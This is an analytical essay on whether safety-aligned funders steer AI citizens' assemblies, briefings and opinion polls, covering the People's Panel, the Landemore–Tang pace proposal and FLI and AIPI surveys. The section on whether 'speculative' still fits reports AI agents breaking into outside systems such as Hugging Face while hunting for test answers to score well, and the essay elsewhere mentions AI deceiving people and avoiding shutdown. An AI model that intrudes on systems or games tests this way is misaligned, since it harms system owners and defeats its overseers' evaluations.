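The coalition's pilot took place at the École normale supérieure (ENS), an elite Paris college that is part of the university PSL. In ENS-PSL's *AI Summit*, the college announced that students would deliberate on the "democratic and ecological regulation of AI" and on principles for developing it for the common good. About 70 students took part. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who helped start the project, invited them to imagine a future with AI, considering work, the environment and healthcare, according to ENS-PSL's *AI in the city* (2025).

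Those themes leave little room for extinction scenarios. The students also met experts who were in Paris for the government's AI summit, but ENS-PSL does not name them, and no list has been found. One or more of them could have talked about runaway AI, but there is no evidence to show whether safety researchers dominated the pilot.

Public conferences ran alongside the assembly on its second day. ENS-PSL's *AI in the city @ ENS* advertised sessions on sustainable development, research ethics, education and online violence. ENS-PSL's *Realizing the Transformative Power of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a session on safety and security, came closest to the concerns of safety-aligned sponsors. One of its nine speakers was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The others included a member of the European Parliament, two people from a health security centre at Johns Hopkins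 University and the head of an industry body for companies that build advanced models. The session was separate from the assembly, and there is no evidence that the students attended it.

Sponsors' affiliations alone can be a misleading guide to what a session covered. The AI Objectives Institute, which has received safety-aligned money from Tallinn, was one of seven groups behind another session, ENS-PSL's *Public AI Congress* (2025). That session was about publicly owned AI infrastructure, which is much closer to the priorities of people who worry about monopolies than to those of people who worry about extinction.

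### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel is much better documented. Its organisers published daily bulletins. The panel met in London during the week of the British government's summit on AI safety and attended parts of the AI Fringe, a series of events meant to widen the discussion beyond the summit's focus on the most advanced models.

Davies reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023) that on the first day members heard Nick Clegg of Meta, Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times, the computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt and Chloe Smith MP. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation then helped them reflect on what they had heard. On the second day, members tried generative AI tools and talked to scientists working on health, education and jobs, and to researchers interested in truth and fairness.

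On the third day, participants attended sessions on the future of work. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) lists the advertised speakers. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) records that participants also questioned four experts of their own and heard a panel on democracy. The following totals count each person once.

| Affiliation | Speakers | Examples |
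|---|---|---|
| Charities, foundations, institutes and professional bodies | 8 | Abeba Birhane (Mozilla Foundation), Abigail Gilbert (Institute for the Future of Work) |
| Governments, parliaments and public bodies | 5 | Chloe Smith MP, Gabriela Ramos (UNESCO) |
| Companies | 4 | Nick Clegg (Meta), Andy Parsons (Adobe) |
| Universities | 4 | Gina Neff (Cambridge), Marietje Schaake (Stanford) |
| Newspapers | 1 | Madhumita Murgia (Financial Times) |
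| Safety-aligned organisations | 0 | |

The total excludes the scientists members met on the second day, because the bulletins don't name them. Someone from a university or a ministry may also worry about catastrophe. Katie Arthur, for instance, worked for the department responsible for the government's summit. Members also heard concerns about advanced AI late in the process, when they watched a recording of the summit's closing session.

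If anyone steered this panel, they steered it towards present harms. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder, and one of its own people, Birhane, contributed to the hour of reflection that closed the members' first day in London. If the Future of Life Institute had paid for the panel and sent Tegmark, critics of safety-aligned sponsors would object, and they would be right to. However, Birhane was only one of many contributors over the four days.

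At an introductory Zoom meeting before the sessions, panel members raised concerns about healthcare, social media, manipulated information, reliance on AI, jobs and whether AI could "get into the wrong hands". By the end of the week they had made seven recommendations, including a global governing body, help for workers and a "black box" recorder that investigators could examine when a system fails. None of the seven mentions extinction or loss of control. The members arrived with mostly everyday worries, so the programme may have given them more or less what they wanted.

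Some members became more hopeful during the learning sessions as they discovered what the tools could not do, according to Davies (2023) in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*. One was surprised that ChatGPT knew nothing about events after 2022. That was true and useful to know in November 2023, but chatbots can now search the web, and reassurance based on such limitations may not last. A safety advocate would say that the members had learned about current tools and very little about where the technology was going. But the briefing that advocate would have preferred would have relied on forecasts, which members couldn't check by typing a question into a chatbot.

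At the Fringe, at least, companies weren't the ones promoting extinction scenarios. In their chapter of its closing paper, industry contributors accepted that existential risks matter, but they wanted the government to put public concerns about present-day AI first and move the debate away from "hype and doom".

### Other exercises

The topics of other sponsors' exercises suggest the same conclusion. In November 2025 the Swiss technology institute EPFL held an assembly of 40 people, whose 20 proposals appear in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The main concerns were cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy, according to the center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. Participants in Meta's forum on AI agents judged proposals about how those agents should behave.

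| Exercise | What participants considered | Kind of risk | Named speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel, 2023 | Everyday AI, work, data, democracy, the summit's conclusions | Mostly present | 22, none safety-aligned |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Fifteen current applications, then present and future effects | Mostly present, with war and cyberattacks | Not established |
| Paris student assembly, 2025 | Work, environment, healthcare | Mostly present | None published |
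| Meta's forum on agents | Proposals for agents' behaviour | Product design | Not established |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | Attitudes to AI and how to regulate it | Mostly present, with cyberattacks | Not established |

No known safety-aligned sponsor paid for any of these five exercises, so they can serve as a baseline. Compared with them, a briefing that gave half its pages to loss of control would be unusual. That emphasis might still be right, because all five could have given a real danger too little space, but the organisers could not justify it as common practice.

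### How to read a briefing text: the Maryland questionnaire

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, is a good text to practise on because the program tried hard to be fair and the wording is public. Respondents spent about twenty minutes reading background material, weighing arguments and answering questions.

The introduction starts with benefits: new medicines, earlier detection of tumours, fewer road deaths and trillions of dollars in growth. It then describes two quite different dangers that it calls "long term or hypothetical". Criminals or enemies could use powerful AI to bring down energy grids or seize control of weapons, or highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm. It tells respondents that other experts consider these concerns exaggerated and that the survey will return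 to them. The text then moves to "immediate concerns", such as wrong information, biased decisions, fake videos and stolen data. The first proposal is to test software before anyone uses it to decide on loans, benefits, jobs or medical cover.

Every sentence is defensible, but several features would still help give a busy respondent the impression that loss of control is the less serious subject.

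The label joins two separate ideas, "long term" and "hypothetical", with "or". A danger can be decades away and still almost certain. "Long term" is doubtful for attacks on power grids, since Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21% by 2030. Loss of control is hypothetical in the sense that no such catastrophe has happened, but many readers will take the word to mean "improbable".

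The order of topics also matters. The survey mentions loss of control early and then sets it aside, so respondents study biased and faulty software while they are fresh. Legislators had already proposed rules for that software, which is a sensible reason for this order, but an organiser who thought an AI takeover likely within ten years would find it much less convincing.

The introduction includes experts who doubt the long-term dangers but none who doubt the immediate ones. It doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view, so a respondent might assume that experts are evenly split or that the doubters are a small fringe.

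A safety-aligned organiser could reverse these choices by writing that some concerns involve harm on a massive scale, while others involve errors in particular decisions, which some experts think existing laws can handle and which the survey will cover later. That version would be about as accurate as Maryland's but would tilt readers the other way. A more even text might separate harms that have happened from harms that experts expect, and give the range of expert estimates of the expected harms.

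There were five arguments for the testing proposal and five against. On average, 82% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 63% for each opposing one, and 79% favoured the proposal in the end. But a supporting argument always came first. Two of the supporting arguments also described real people who had lost their wages, homes or medical treatment. The opposing arguments were about costs, innovation and bureaucracy, which are harder to picture. The argument about bias was the least persuasive of the five in favour, at 77%.

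Every respondent read the same introduction, so this doesn't prove that the wording changed anyone's answer. The researchers could easily have tested the effect by giving half the sample the reversed version. The introduction shows only that careful researchers with no known safety-aligned funder can also frame the subject, and that in this case they played down the extreme dangers.

### What organisers would need to disclose

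Outsiders could examine Maryland's wording because the university published it, but they can't do the same for the experts in Paris. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard form for this sort of disclosure, called a Democratic System Card. Whoever fills it in describes how an exercise works, assesses its quality against a list of questions and then judges how much power a decision-maker could safely give it.

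Some of the questions bear directly on briefing materials and speakers:

- **Informedness:** did the information come from subject experts, existing authorities, a broad range of the public, the people most affected and the powerful organisations whose cooperation a decision needs?
- **Robustness:** how vulnerable was the process to manipulation, and to false claims of manipulation?
- **Legibility:** can outsiders find, understand and verify how the process ran and what information went into the decision?

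Disclosure protects organisers as well as members, because an honest organiser who publishes nothing can't answer an unfair accusation.

The card would miss a good deal, though. The People's Panel would score well on informedness, with subject experts, a government department, charities and two large technology companies among its speakers. The absence of anyone who specialises in loss of control would not show up, because "subject experts" could mean experts in anything. The card also has no question about who paid for the exercise or who picked the speakers. For an audit of steering, organisers would need to add:

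- who wrote the briefing materials, who commented on the drafts and what changed as a result
- who proposed, approved and rejected each speaker, and who funds the speaker's employer
- how long each speaker had, and on which risks
- which speakers the members requested, and whether they came
- what members thought before and after the sessions

The first two items would show whether a sponsor's view shaped the materials. The answers from before and after would help answer the harder question of whether the materials changed anyone's conclusions. Organisers could protect rejected speakers by publishing their fields and affiliations without their names. The whole record might take a few days to prepare, which is little compared with three weekends of sixty people's time.

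How much disclosure is reasonable depends on how the result is used. Ovadya and colleagues rank exercises from zero, where an authority decides alone, to five, where the public process also controls when and how such processes are held. They put Meta's forums at level one because the results only inform the company. A slanted briefing does limited damage at that level because Meta can ignore the result, but at level three the decision is binding, so the same briefing would in effect determine the rule.

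A critic of safety-aligned money would want to know that the card's lead author works for the AI & Democracy Foundation, which has received grants from Tallinn, and that two of his co-authors worked for Meta. There is no reason to think that either connection explains why the card has no question about funders, but a description of how the card was made should mention both.

Shared materials will make such records more important, because a slanted paragraph in a toolkit could reach every town that uses it. In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in global AI governance, held open workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its 31 listed supporters include Connected by Data, Missions Publiques, and two organizations that have received Tallinn's money, the AI & Democracy Foundation and the Odyssean Institute. Open workshops are a good precaution,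 since people with different worries can object before the text is final.

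## Do the 2026 plans for assemblies on slowing AI assume the danger they ask about?

The main plan assumes the danger. In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, the Yale political theorist who helped start the Paris pilot, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a global citizens' assembly to set the pace of the most advanced ("frontier") AI. Their case depends on those systems being dangerous. A month earlier, Landemore had published a different plan, with questions that someone who dismisses the danger could answer just as easily. There is no sign that a safety-aligned donor chose the September topic. The heads of the largest AI companies had raised it eleven days before the proposal.

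### The case for an assembly on pace

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, describe a race on two levels, among companies and between the United States and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down, so the race between states is the companies' best excuse. An agreement among chief executives wouldn't end that race, because neither government wants to slow down first.

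People often call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt. In that game, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only if he expects someone else to leave. The stag here is a frontier that advances slowly enough for people to make it safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

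Each hunter needs assurance that the others will stay. For AI, Landemore and Tang say, that takes verification and a witness whom every party finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of continuing access to their systems that employees have, which partly meets the need for verification. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom a company brings in and who apply its own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier labs and national governments.

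The assumption of danger is in the payoffs. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each country, while getting ahead alone is worth 6 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster. A government that puts the chance of disaster at one in two values the lead at 3, and would rather slow down if its rival does. One that puts it at one in twenty values the lead at 5.7, and will race even if it trusts its rival completely. A credible witness would not change the second government's mind. President Trump sounds much closer to the second government than the first. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

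An opinion essay can reasonably assume that AI is dangerous. If the briefing for assembly members did the same, they could still vote for full speed, but they would be answering people who had already called the technology "dangerously powerful".

Tang, one of the two proposers, has also answered the question in public. Two days before the essay appeared, she told a Japanese television programme that translation tools should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for systems nobody understands should go to areas known to be safe. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), from a public archive of speeches, records the exchange. Asked about extinction, she said things didn't need to go that far, because irreversible harm was already serious trouble. Her example was a world that had lost video calls and shared documents when the next pandemic arrived. Her settled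 view on pace therefore doesn't rest on an extinction scenario.

### Who would pay and who would choose the evidence

Landemore named her preferred payers in August 2026. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, and produce a draft statement of principles within months.
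2. People from different countries deliberate with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, lead to a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

She asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to contribute resources, and asked governments to provide public money and official standing for the third stage. The United Nations would convene the final assembly. She did not say who would choose the evidence or the speakers.

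The first stage may involve choosing little evidence, but the companies' models would turn the answers into a text. Landemore recognises the problem and cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 models with a values survey covering 88 countries, in which the models' responses often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. As a partial remedy, she proposes having several models argue so that their disagreements are recorded, though she concedes that a few companies would control all the models. Noema, the magazine that published both essays, discloses that she used Anthropic's model Claude to brainstorm how the stages would fit together.

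The September condition of independence is stricter. Its reasoning about evaluators implies that a consultation OpenAI runs on its own chatbot would reassure nobody in Beijing. If the condition covers money as well as control, it rules out both of the payers Landemore turned to in August, leaving international bodies, foundations and rich individuals. A foundation worried about runaway AI would be among the likeliest to pay for a global assembly about slowing AI down, so the condition could exclude two interested parties and still let in a third. The organisers could limit the harm by capping any one donor's share of the budget.

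Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) were already arguing for public deliberation on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, published in June 2023, eleven months before Tang joined CIP. That weakens another objection critics might raise, that Tang is a senior research fellow at CIP, which has had grants from two safety-aligned funders.

Tang also doesn't talk like someone repeating a safety-aligned donor's opinions. In a July 2026 talk in Tokyo (SayIt, 2026), she blamed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for frightening everyone with the idea of an AI that pursues a goal regardless of the consequences. She said the major labs still follow its "old playbook", and that training AI to obey out of fear could teach it to deceive. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), a series that criticises the dominant accounts of AI, includes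 an interview with her.

Tang's job as Taiwan's cyber ambassador is a bigger problem for the plan than the fellowship is. The assembly needs Beijing's trust, and Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, so someone other than Tang would probably have to convene it.

### Where the call for a slower pace came from

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and matched Amodei's promise of access for evaluators. Elon Musk said "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the idea. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, notes that Altman, Musk and Hassabis did little to work out the details. He writes that before Amodei's call, AI companies had tended to ask governments for quick action that would not slow development.

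The demand had spread well beyond the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, both called for stronger oversight at an event named the Pro-Human Assembly, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. On the day the essay appeared, Altman told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). An assembly organiser could therefore have chosen the topic that month without a foundation suggesting it.

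A critic could reply that the lab leaders and the donors belong to the same circle. This objection has some merit, since Moskovitz invested in Anthropic and Tang herself says that Anthropic grew out of Bostrom's philosophy. But Bannon is much harder to place in that circle.

The companies also have an interest in a coordinated slowdown, since it would tend to keep today's leaders in the lead. But unlike the 2023 moratorium call, the 2026 calls came with a promise from Anthropic and OpenAI that outsiders can check. If the companies break it, Kayser-Bril's account will look much stronger.

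### Two sets of questions

Landemore wrote in August that "doomism and competitiveness anxiety are terrible organizing principles." She complained that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which people may lose control of superintelligent AI, treats the public as a population for elites to protect. She wanted to ask people what AI is for. Yet she also wrote that world leaders must protect humanity from the risk of extinction. She thought people would respond better to a hopeful story they had helped to write.

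| | August questions | September task |
|---|---|---|
| What people would decide | What they want AI to do for them, "if anything"; what it should never do; who should govern it, and by what principles | How fast frontier AI should advance |
| What the wording takes for granted | AI needs some limits and someone to govern it | Speed is the thing to control |
| Possible answer from someone who thinks the danger overblown | A long list of uses and few prohibitions | Full speed |
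| Possible answer from someone who fears extinction | Never build a system that people can't switch off | A halt |
| Where biased benefits software fits | Among the things AI should never do | Nowhere obvious |

Both designs let participants reject the fear of catastrophe. The August questions are better on the last row, because someone whose brother lost his benefit through the council's software can describe what happened without leaving the subject. To stay on the subject in September, that person would have to argue that slowing the development of frontier models would improve the council's software.

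The change of subject seems to have followed the news. Amodei made his call between the two essays, and after that, powerful people might listen to an assembly on pace. That is a legitimate reason to hold one, but it also means that the companies' leaders had a large part in choosing the question.

Other plans from 2026 were closer to the August approach. Nathan Gardels, Noema's editor, endorsed Landemore's three stages in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*. His support is hardly independent, since he co-founded the institute that publishes the magazine. He compared the second stage to Engaged California, a state platform where residents discuss AI's effects on work and society. The Citizens' Track on AI has three stated goals, which concern global dialogue, local decisions and people's varied experiences of AI. None mentions pace or catastrophe.

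### Whether "speculative" still fits

By autumn 2026, the idea of AI systems breaking into other people's computers without anyone telling them to was no longer speculative. Critics of safety-aligned sponsors usually use that word for the dangers that worry the sponsors, and it was reasonable for this one in March 2023. But Hendrix reports several incidents in which agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on outside systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Tang, the agents were trying to get a high score on a test and went looking for the answers.

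Deliberate misuse has also become easier to document. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, lists headlines from a single Anthropic safety report, including Iran's use of the company's AI to target American warships, a Houthi attempt to build ballistic missiles with it, and a possible attempt at biological weapons that Anthropic blocked.

Extinction through an AI takeover is speculative in the sense that it has never happened, but it is less clear that there is no evidence it could. Although agents have been recorded breaking into servers, it is still an inference that this could lead to a system nobody can stop. Tang offers a precedent in the Morris worm, a self-copying program that paralysed a sizeable share of the early internet, and calls it a warning shot. But the internet recovered, so someone who expects society to cope with AI could cite the worm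 too.

The Hugging Face breach also involves both kinds of risk. It was a present harm to the company whose systems the agents entered, and it is among the best evidence available for worrying about loss of control.

A critic can accept all of this and still object to the agenda. Hendrix takes the incidents seriously, remarks on the "vivid imaginations" of AI executives, and asks who sets the pace. If an assembly voted to halve the speed of development and everyone obeyed, the same few companies would own the same systems, only later. The vote would do nothing about what António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, that month called an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a handful of corporations and individuals. Even if every sentence in the briefing was true, the question would leave out the concerns of people who care most about ownership, or about who pays when an agent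 breaks into a hospital.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that civil society should write the rules, rather than the AI industry or the universities it increasingly funds, because only an independent founder can bind the powerful. This is a stronger objection to Landemore's August plan, which relies on the companies to begin the work, than to the September one.

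### What an assembly could sensibly decide

In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an October interview with Tang by observing that public demand for regulation has surged, but that polls give only a rough idea of what people would think of particular proposals. An assembly can give a more detailed picture, provided its members get a question they can answer.

Deciding how fast AI should advance involves two questions. The first is how likely a disaster is at a given speed. Assembly members can't work that out for themselves in a few weekends, so they will depend on the experts they hear, and whoever picks the speakers will largely decide the answer. The second is how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research or cheaper services. Forty people chosen by lot have at least as good a claim to answer that as any expert.

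Organisers could avoid assuming the danger by presenting the full range of expert estimates and asking members what chance of catastrophe would justify a slowdown. A member who thinks the chance is zero could answer "one in a hundred" without conceding any risk. Specialists would then have to argue in public about whether the real figure is above or below the members' limit. The question would still be useful to someone who fears catastrophe.

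An assembly would also be far too slow to handle an emergency such as the Hugging Face breach. But it could decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency, for example whether they may order a company to switch off a model, and judge afterwards whether they kept to those limits.

A blunter objection is that much of the public has been wrong about vaccines and nuclear power and will be wrong about AI. Supporters of assemblies reply that members study the subject before they vote. They do, so the choice of briefing materials matters even more.

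Even a vote for a slower pace wouldn't show that the briefing had steered anyone. In five American polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, so an assembly of Americans might well vote that way without any briefing. A global assembly is harder to predict, since Chinese respondents in the polling that Sacks cited were much more hopeful about AI than Americans were.

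## Do polls from safety-aligned groups use slanted questions?

Some polls from safety-aligned groups use slanted questions, though they seldom do it by scaring respondents about extinction first. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute usually present both sides of an argument before asking for an opinion. The slant comes more from the answers they offer, the subjects they leave out and the way they describe the results. Pollsters with no known safety-aligned sponsor find about as much demand for regulation. Their polls are less useful for checking the Future of Life Institute's best-known finding, that most Americans don't want superhuman AI built until it is proven safe, because they rarely ask about it.

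### How a questionnaire changes the answer

The clearest example comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), one of the groups Tallinn funds. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely voters answered two consecutive questions about a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was compulsory safety measures. Only the alternative differed between the questions. Campaigners for and against a ban could each accurately quote the figure that suited them.

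The way a poll describes AI can also affect its results. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, estimated in April 2023 that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Monmouth University had put the figure at 9% earlier that year. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people picture hostile robots. It also offered fewer answer options, and 46% of its respondents said AI would do equal good and harm, compared with 19% of Rethink's.

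A preamble most sways people who have never thought about the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) cites an extreme case in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed nearly a millionfold depending on the format, and those who saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. AI Impacts ran a small poll about extinction, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, and one reader was struck that adding counterarguments reversed the effect of the arguments.

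Question order has a similar effect. Someone who has just answered ten questions about biological weapons will probably still be thinking of them when the pollster asks how they feel about AI in general. Many respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo in which 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right, at least a tenth of respondents considered both outcomes likely. Few of them can have had a worked-out view, although the two answers don't strictly contradict each other.

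In their research review *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that poll results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. No wording is perfectly neutral, so a reasonable test of slant is whether someone who disagrees with the sponsor would accept the question as fair.

### The Future of Life Institute's surveys

The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through an online panel. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) announced three main results:

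- 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.
- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI.
- 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

The preamble to the institute's poll, reproduced in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), was fairly even-handed. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI and were told that its development was controversial, with "enormous benefits" set against "extreme risks". They then rated six benefits, including an end to disease and ageing, and six risks, including human extinction. If the interview followed the order of the published results, respondents had read about extinction before they gave their overall opinion, but they had also read about abundance and space travel.

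One sentence leans towards the sponsor's view. In it, respondents read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks". That is true, but many others disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, the median answer was 10%.

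The list of risks from superhuman AI is a bigger problem. Besides extinction, respondents could rate AI that becomes impossible to control, AI that improves beyond human intervention, AI that replaces human decision-making, concentrated power and a transformation of society's values. The list left out fraud, privacy and biased decisions. The separate list for expert-level AI included mass unemployment and military surveillance. The institute announced that "replacement" and "extinction" were the top reasons against development, but between 61% and 66% of respondents endorsed each risk on the superhuman list. With a margin of error of 2.2 points, almost any of them could have come first. Another 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some presumably thought it too unlikely to matter, and others may have misread a confusing scale.

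Bryson Gillette also scored people on what they knew about current AI. Among high scorers, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to proceed, compared with 48% of low scorers, and the institute concluded that knowledgeable people want tighter safeguards. But to score well, a respondent had to know that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. Both claims are defensible, but people who follow AI safety are especially likely to know them, so the score partly measures familiarity with the sponsor's concerns. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

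The institute stretched its results most in publicising them. Bryson Gillette's figures allow a rough reconstruction of opinion on superhuman AI:

| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | About 34% |
| Answers that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
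| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder | About 4% |

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes the survey's last substantive answer as support for "the current status quo of unregulated development". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, then said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes people who were unsure, and about one in nine who would let companies carry on as they would with any other product. The survey supports a figure of 64%, which is already a large majority.

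The 73% support for heavy regulation also needs context, because respondents could support several approaches at once. The third most popular was regulating AI like ordinary software, which drew more support than an immediate pause (64%). Respondents apparently favored most options described as regulation, including this fairly light one, which the institute's announcement doesn't mention.

A later poll has more slant in the question itself. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, 80% preferred one vision of AI's future and 10% preferred the other (*Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI*, 2026). The winning statement combined human control with protection for children, privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and companies' accountability for harm. The losing one combined fast progress, few rules and trust in markets, which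 few of the institute's opponents would accept as a fair statement of their position. A father who wants chatbots kept away from his children but also wants new medicines quickly has to choose the first statement or give up protection for his children.

However, the principles bundled in the February poll count against the charge of crowding out. Most concern present harms, such as addictive chatbots, unlabelled AI content and companies that avoid liability. The summary doesn't mention extinction, and its one item on superintelligence is a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Of respondents, 69% favoured this prohibition and 9% opposed it.

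### The AI Policy Institute's polls

AIPI's June 2026 questionnaire never mentions extinction either. In eight of its policy questions, respondents read one argument from supporters and one from critics or opponents. On whistleblower protection, for instance, they read that employees may be the only people who know about a safety problem, and also that the law could expose companies to costly disputes and leaks. Across the eight questions, support averages 65% and opposition 18%. AIPI (2025) used a similar format in January 2025, when 64% sided with the case for cybersecurity requirements and 15% with the case against. The supporters' argument always comes first in the printed text, as it does in the Maryland questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025).

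Three other questions include no opposing argument. One combines the claim that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" with the claim that Congress should address it, so people who doubt the risk but think Congress should look into it anyway have no accurate answer. The other two call for an "off switch" and for companies to prove that they can control AI smarter than humans before they build it. Agreement with the three averages 84%, nineteen points above the average for the questions that give both sides. Part of that gap must come from the subjects, since an off switch is easier to like than an international agreement. But the 84% figure is less trustworthy than the average for the two-sided questions, and campaigners should quote it with more care.

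The choice of topics supports the accusation more than the wording does. The questions repeatedly cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, nuclear attacks and loss of control. None covers deepfakes, privacy or biased decisions, and job protection appears only as part of a package of rules for data centres. AIPI's results therefore show that voters want tests for dangerous capabilities, but not how they rank those dangers against fraud. This omission matters because in YouGov's *AI* (2026), a spring 2026 survey of 1,099 adult citizens, 81% were concerned about deepfakes and 45% about AI ending the human race.

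AIPI deserves some credit for asking about the ban twice. A group interested only in a big number would have stopped at 63%.

### Two polls about extinction

After the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov found that 58–61% supported a pause on some AI research. In 2023, Rethink Priorities tested whether different wording would change the results. In one version of its question, YouGov had told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink wrote only that "some" had, and added that other leaders disagreed. It sampled 2,523 people and used 2,444 responses to estimate opinion among all American adults, finding 51% in support and 25% opposed.

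The opposing view may not explain the drop. One of YouGov's three versions also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% of the respondents who saw it still favoured a pause. Rethink also used a different panel and adjusted its results differently, so its poll can't isolate the effect of any one change.

Several of Rethink's results were unhelpful to people campaigning on extinction. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war, and 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Rethink warned that more extreme positions might have little mass appeal. It also pointed out that "How concerned are you?" is ambiguous, since answers may reflect how likely people think a disaster is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. The figures are old, from when far fewer people had used AI, but the method holds up well.

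The Argument, an American opinion magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its write-up names no outside sponsor, so this may not be a poll from a safety-aligned group. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause humanity's extinction, while only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The public write-up leaves out the exact question and answer options, so readers can't tell whether respondents saw a time limit or an opposing view. The headline's claim that these voters don't care also goes further than the data, because a voter can care about extinction without ranking AI among their top two issues.

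| Poll | Extinction named before the opinion? | Opposing view? | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Probably, as one of six risks | Yes, including six benefits | 64% against building superhuman AI now or ever |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Not in the published summary | Yes, but in a bundle | 80% to 10% for the "pro-human" statement |
| AIPI, June 2026 | No | In most policy questions, but not in the three on control | 65% for formal safety reviews |
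| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Apparently not, in the question on a pause | Yes | 51% for a pause |
| The Argument, mid-2026 | Extinction was the subject | Not published | 27% think extinction likely |

### What pollsters without safety-aligned sponsors found

Defenders of these polls usually argue that Americans worry about AI no matter who asks them. The Future of Life Institute makes this argument for its own results, citing Pew, Quinnipiac and YouGov.

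The best comparison is on regulation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 74% of adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Future of Life Institute ran its survey about halfway between those dates, in October 2025. If opinion moved steadily, Quinnipiac would have found about 71.5% then. The institute found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development, and the 1.5-point gap is well within the combined margin of error of roughly four points.

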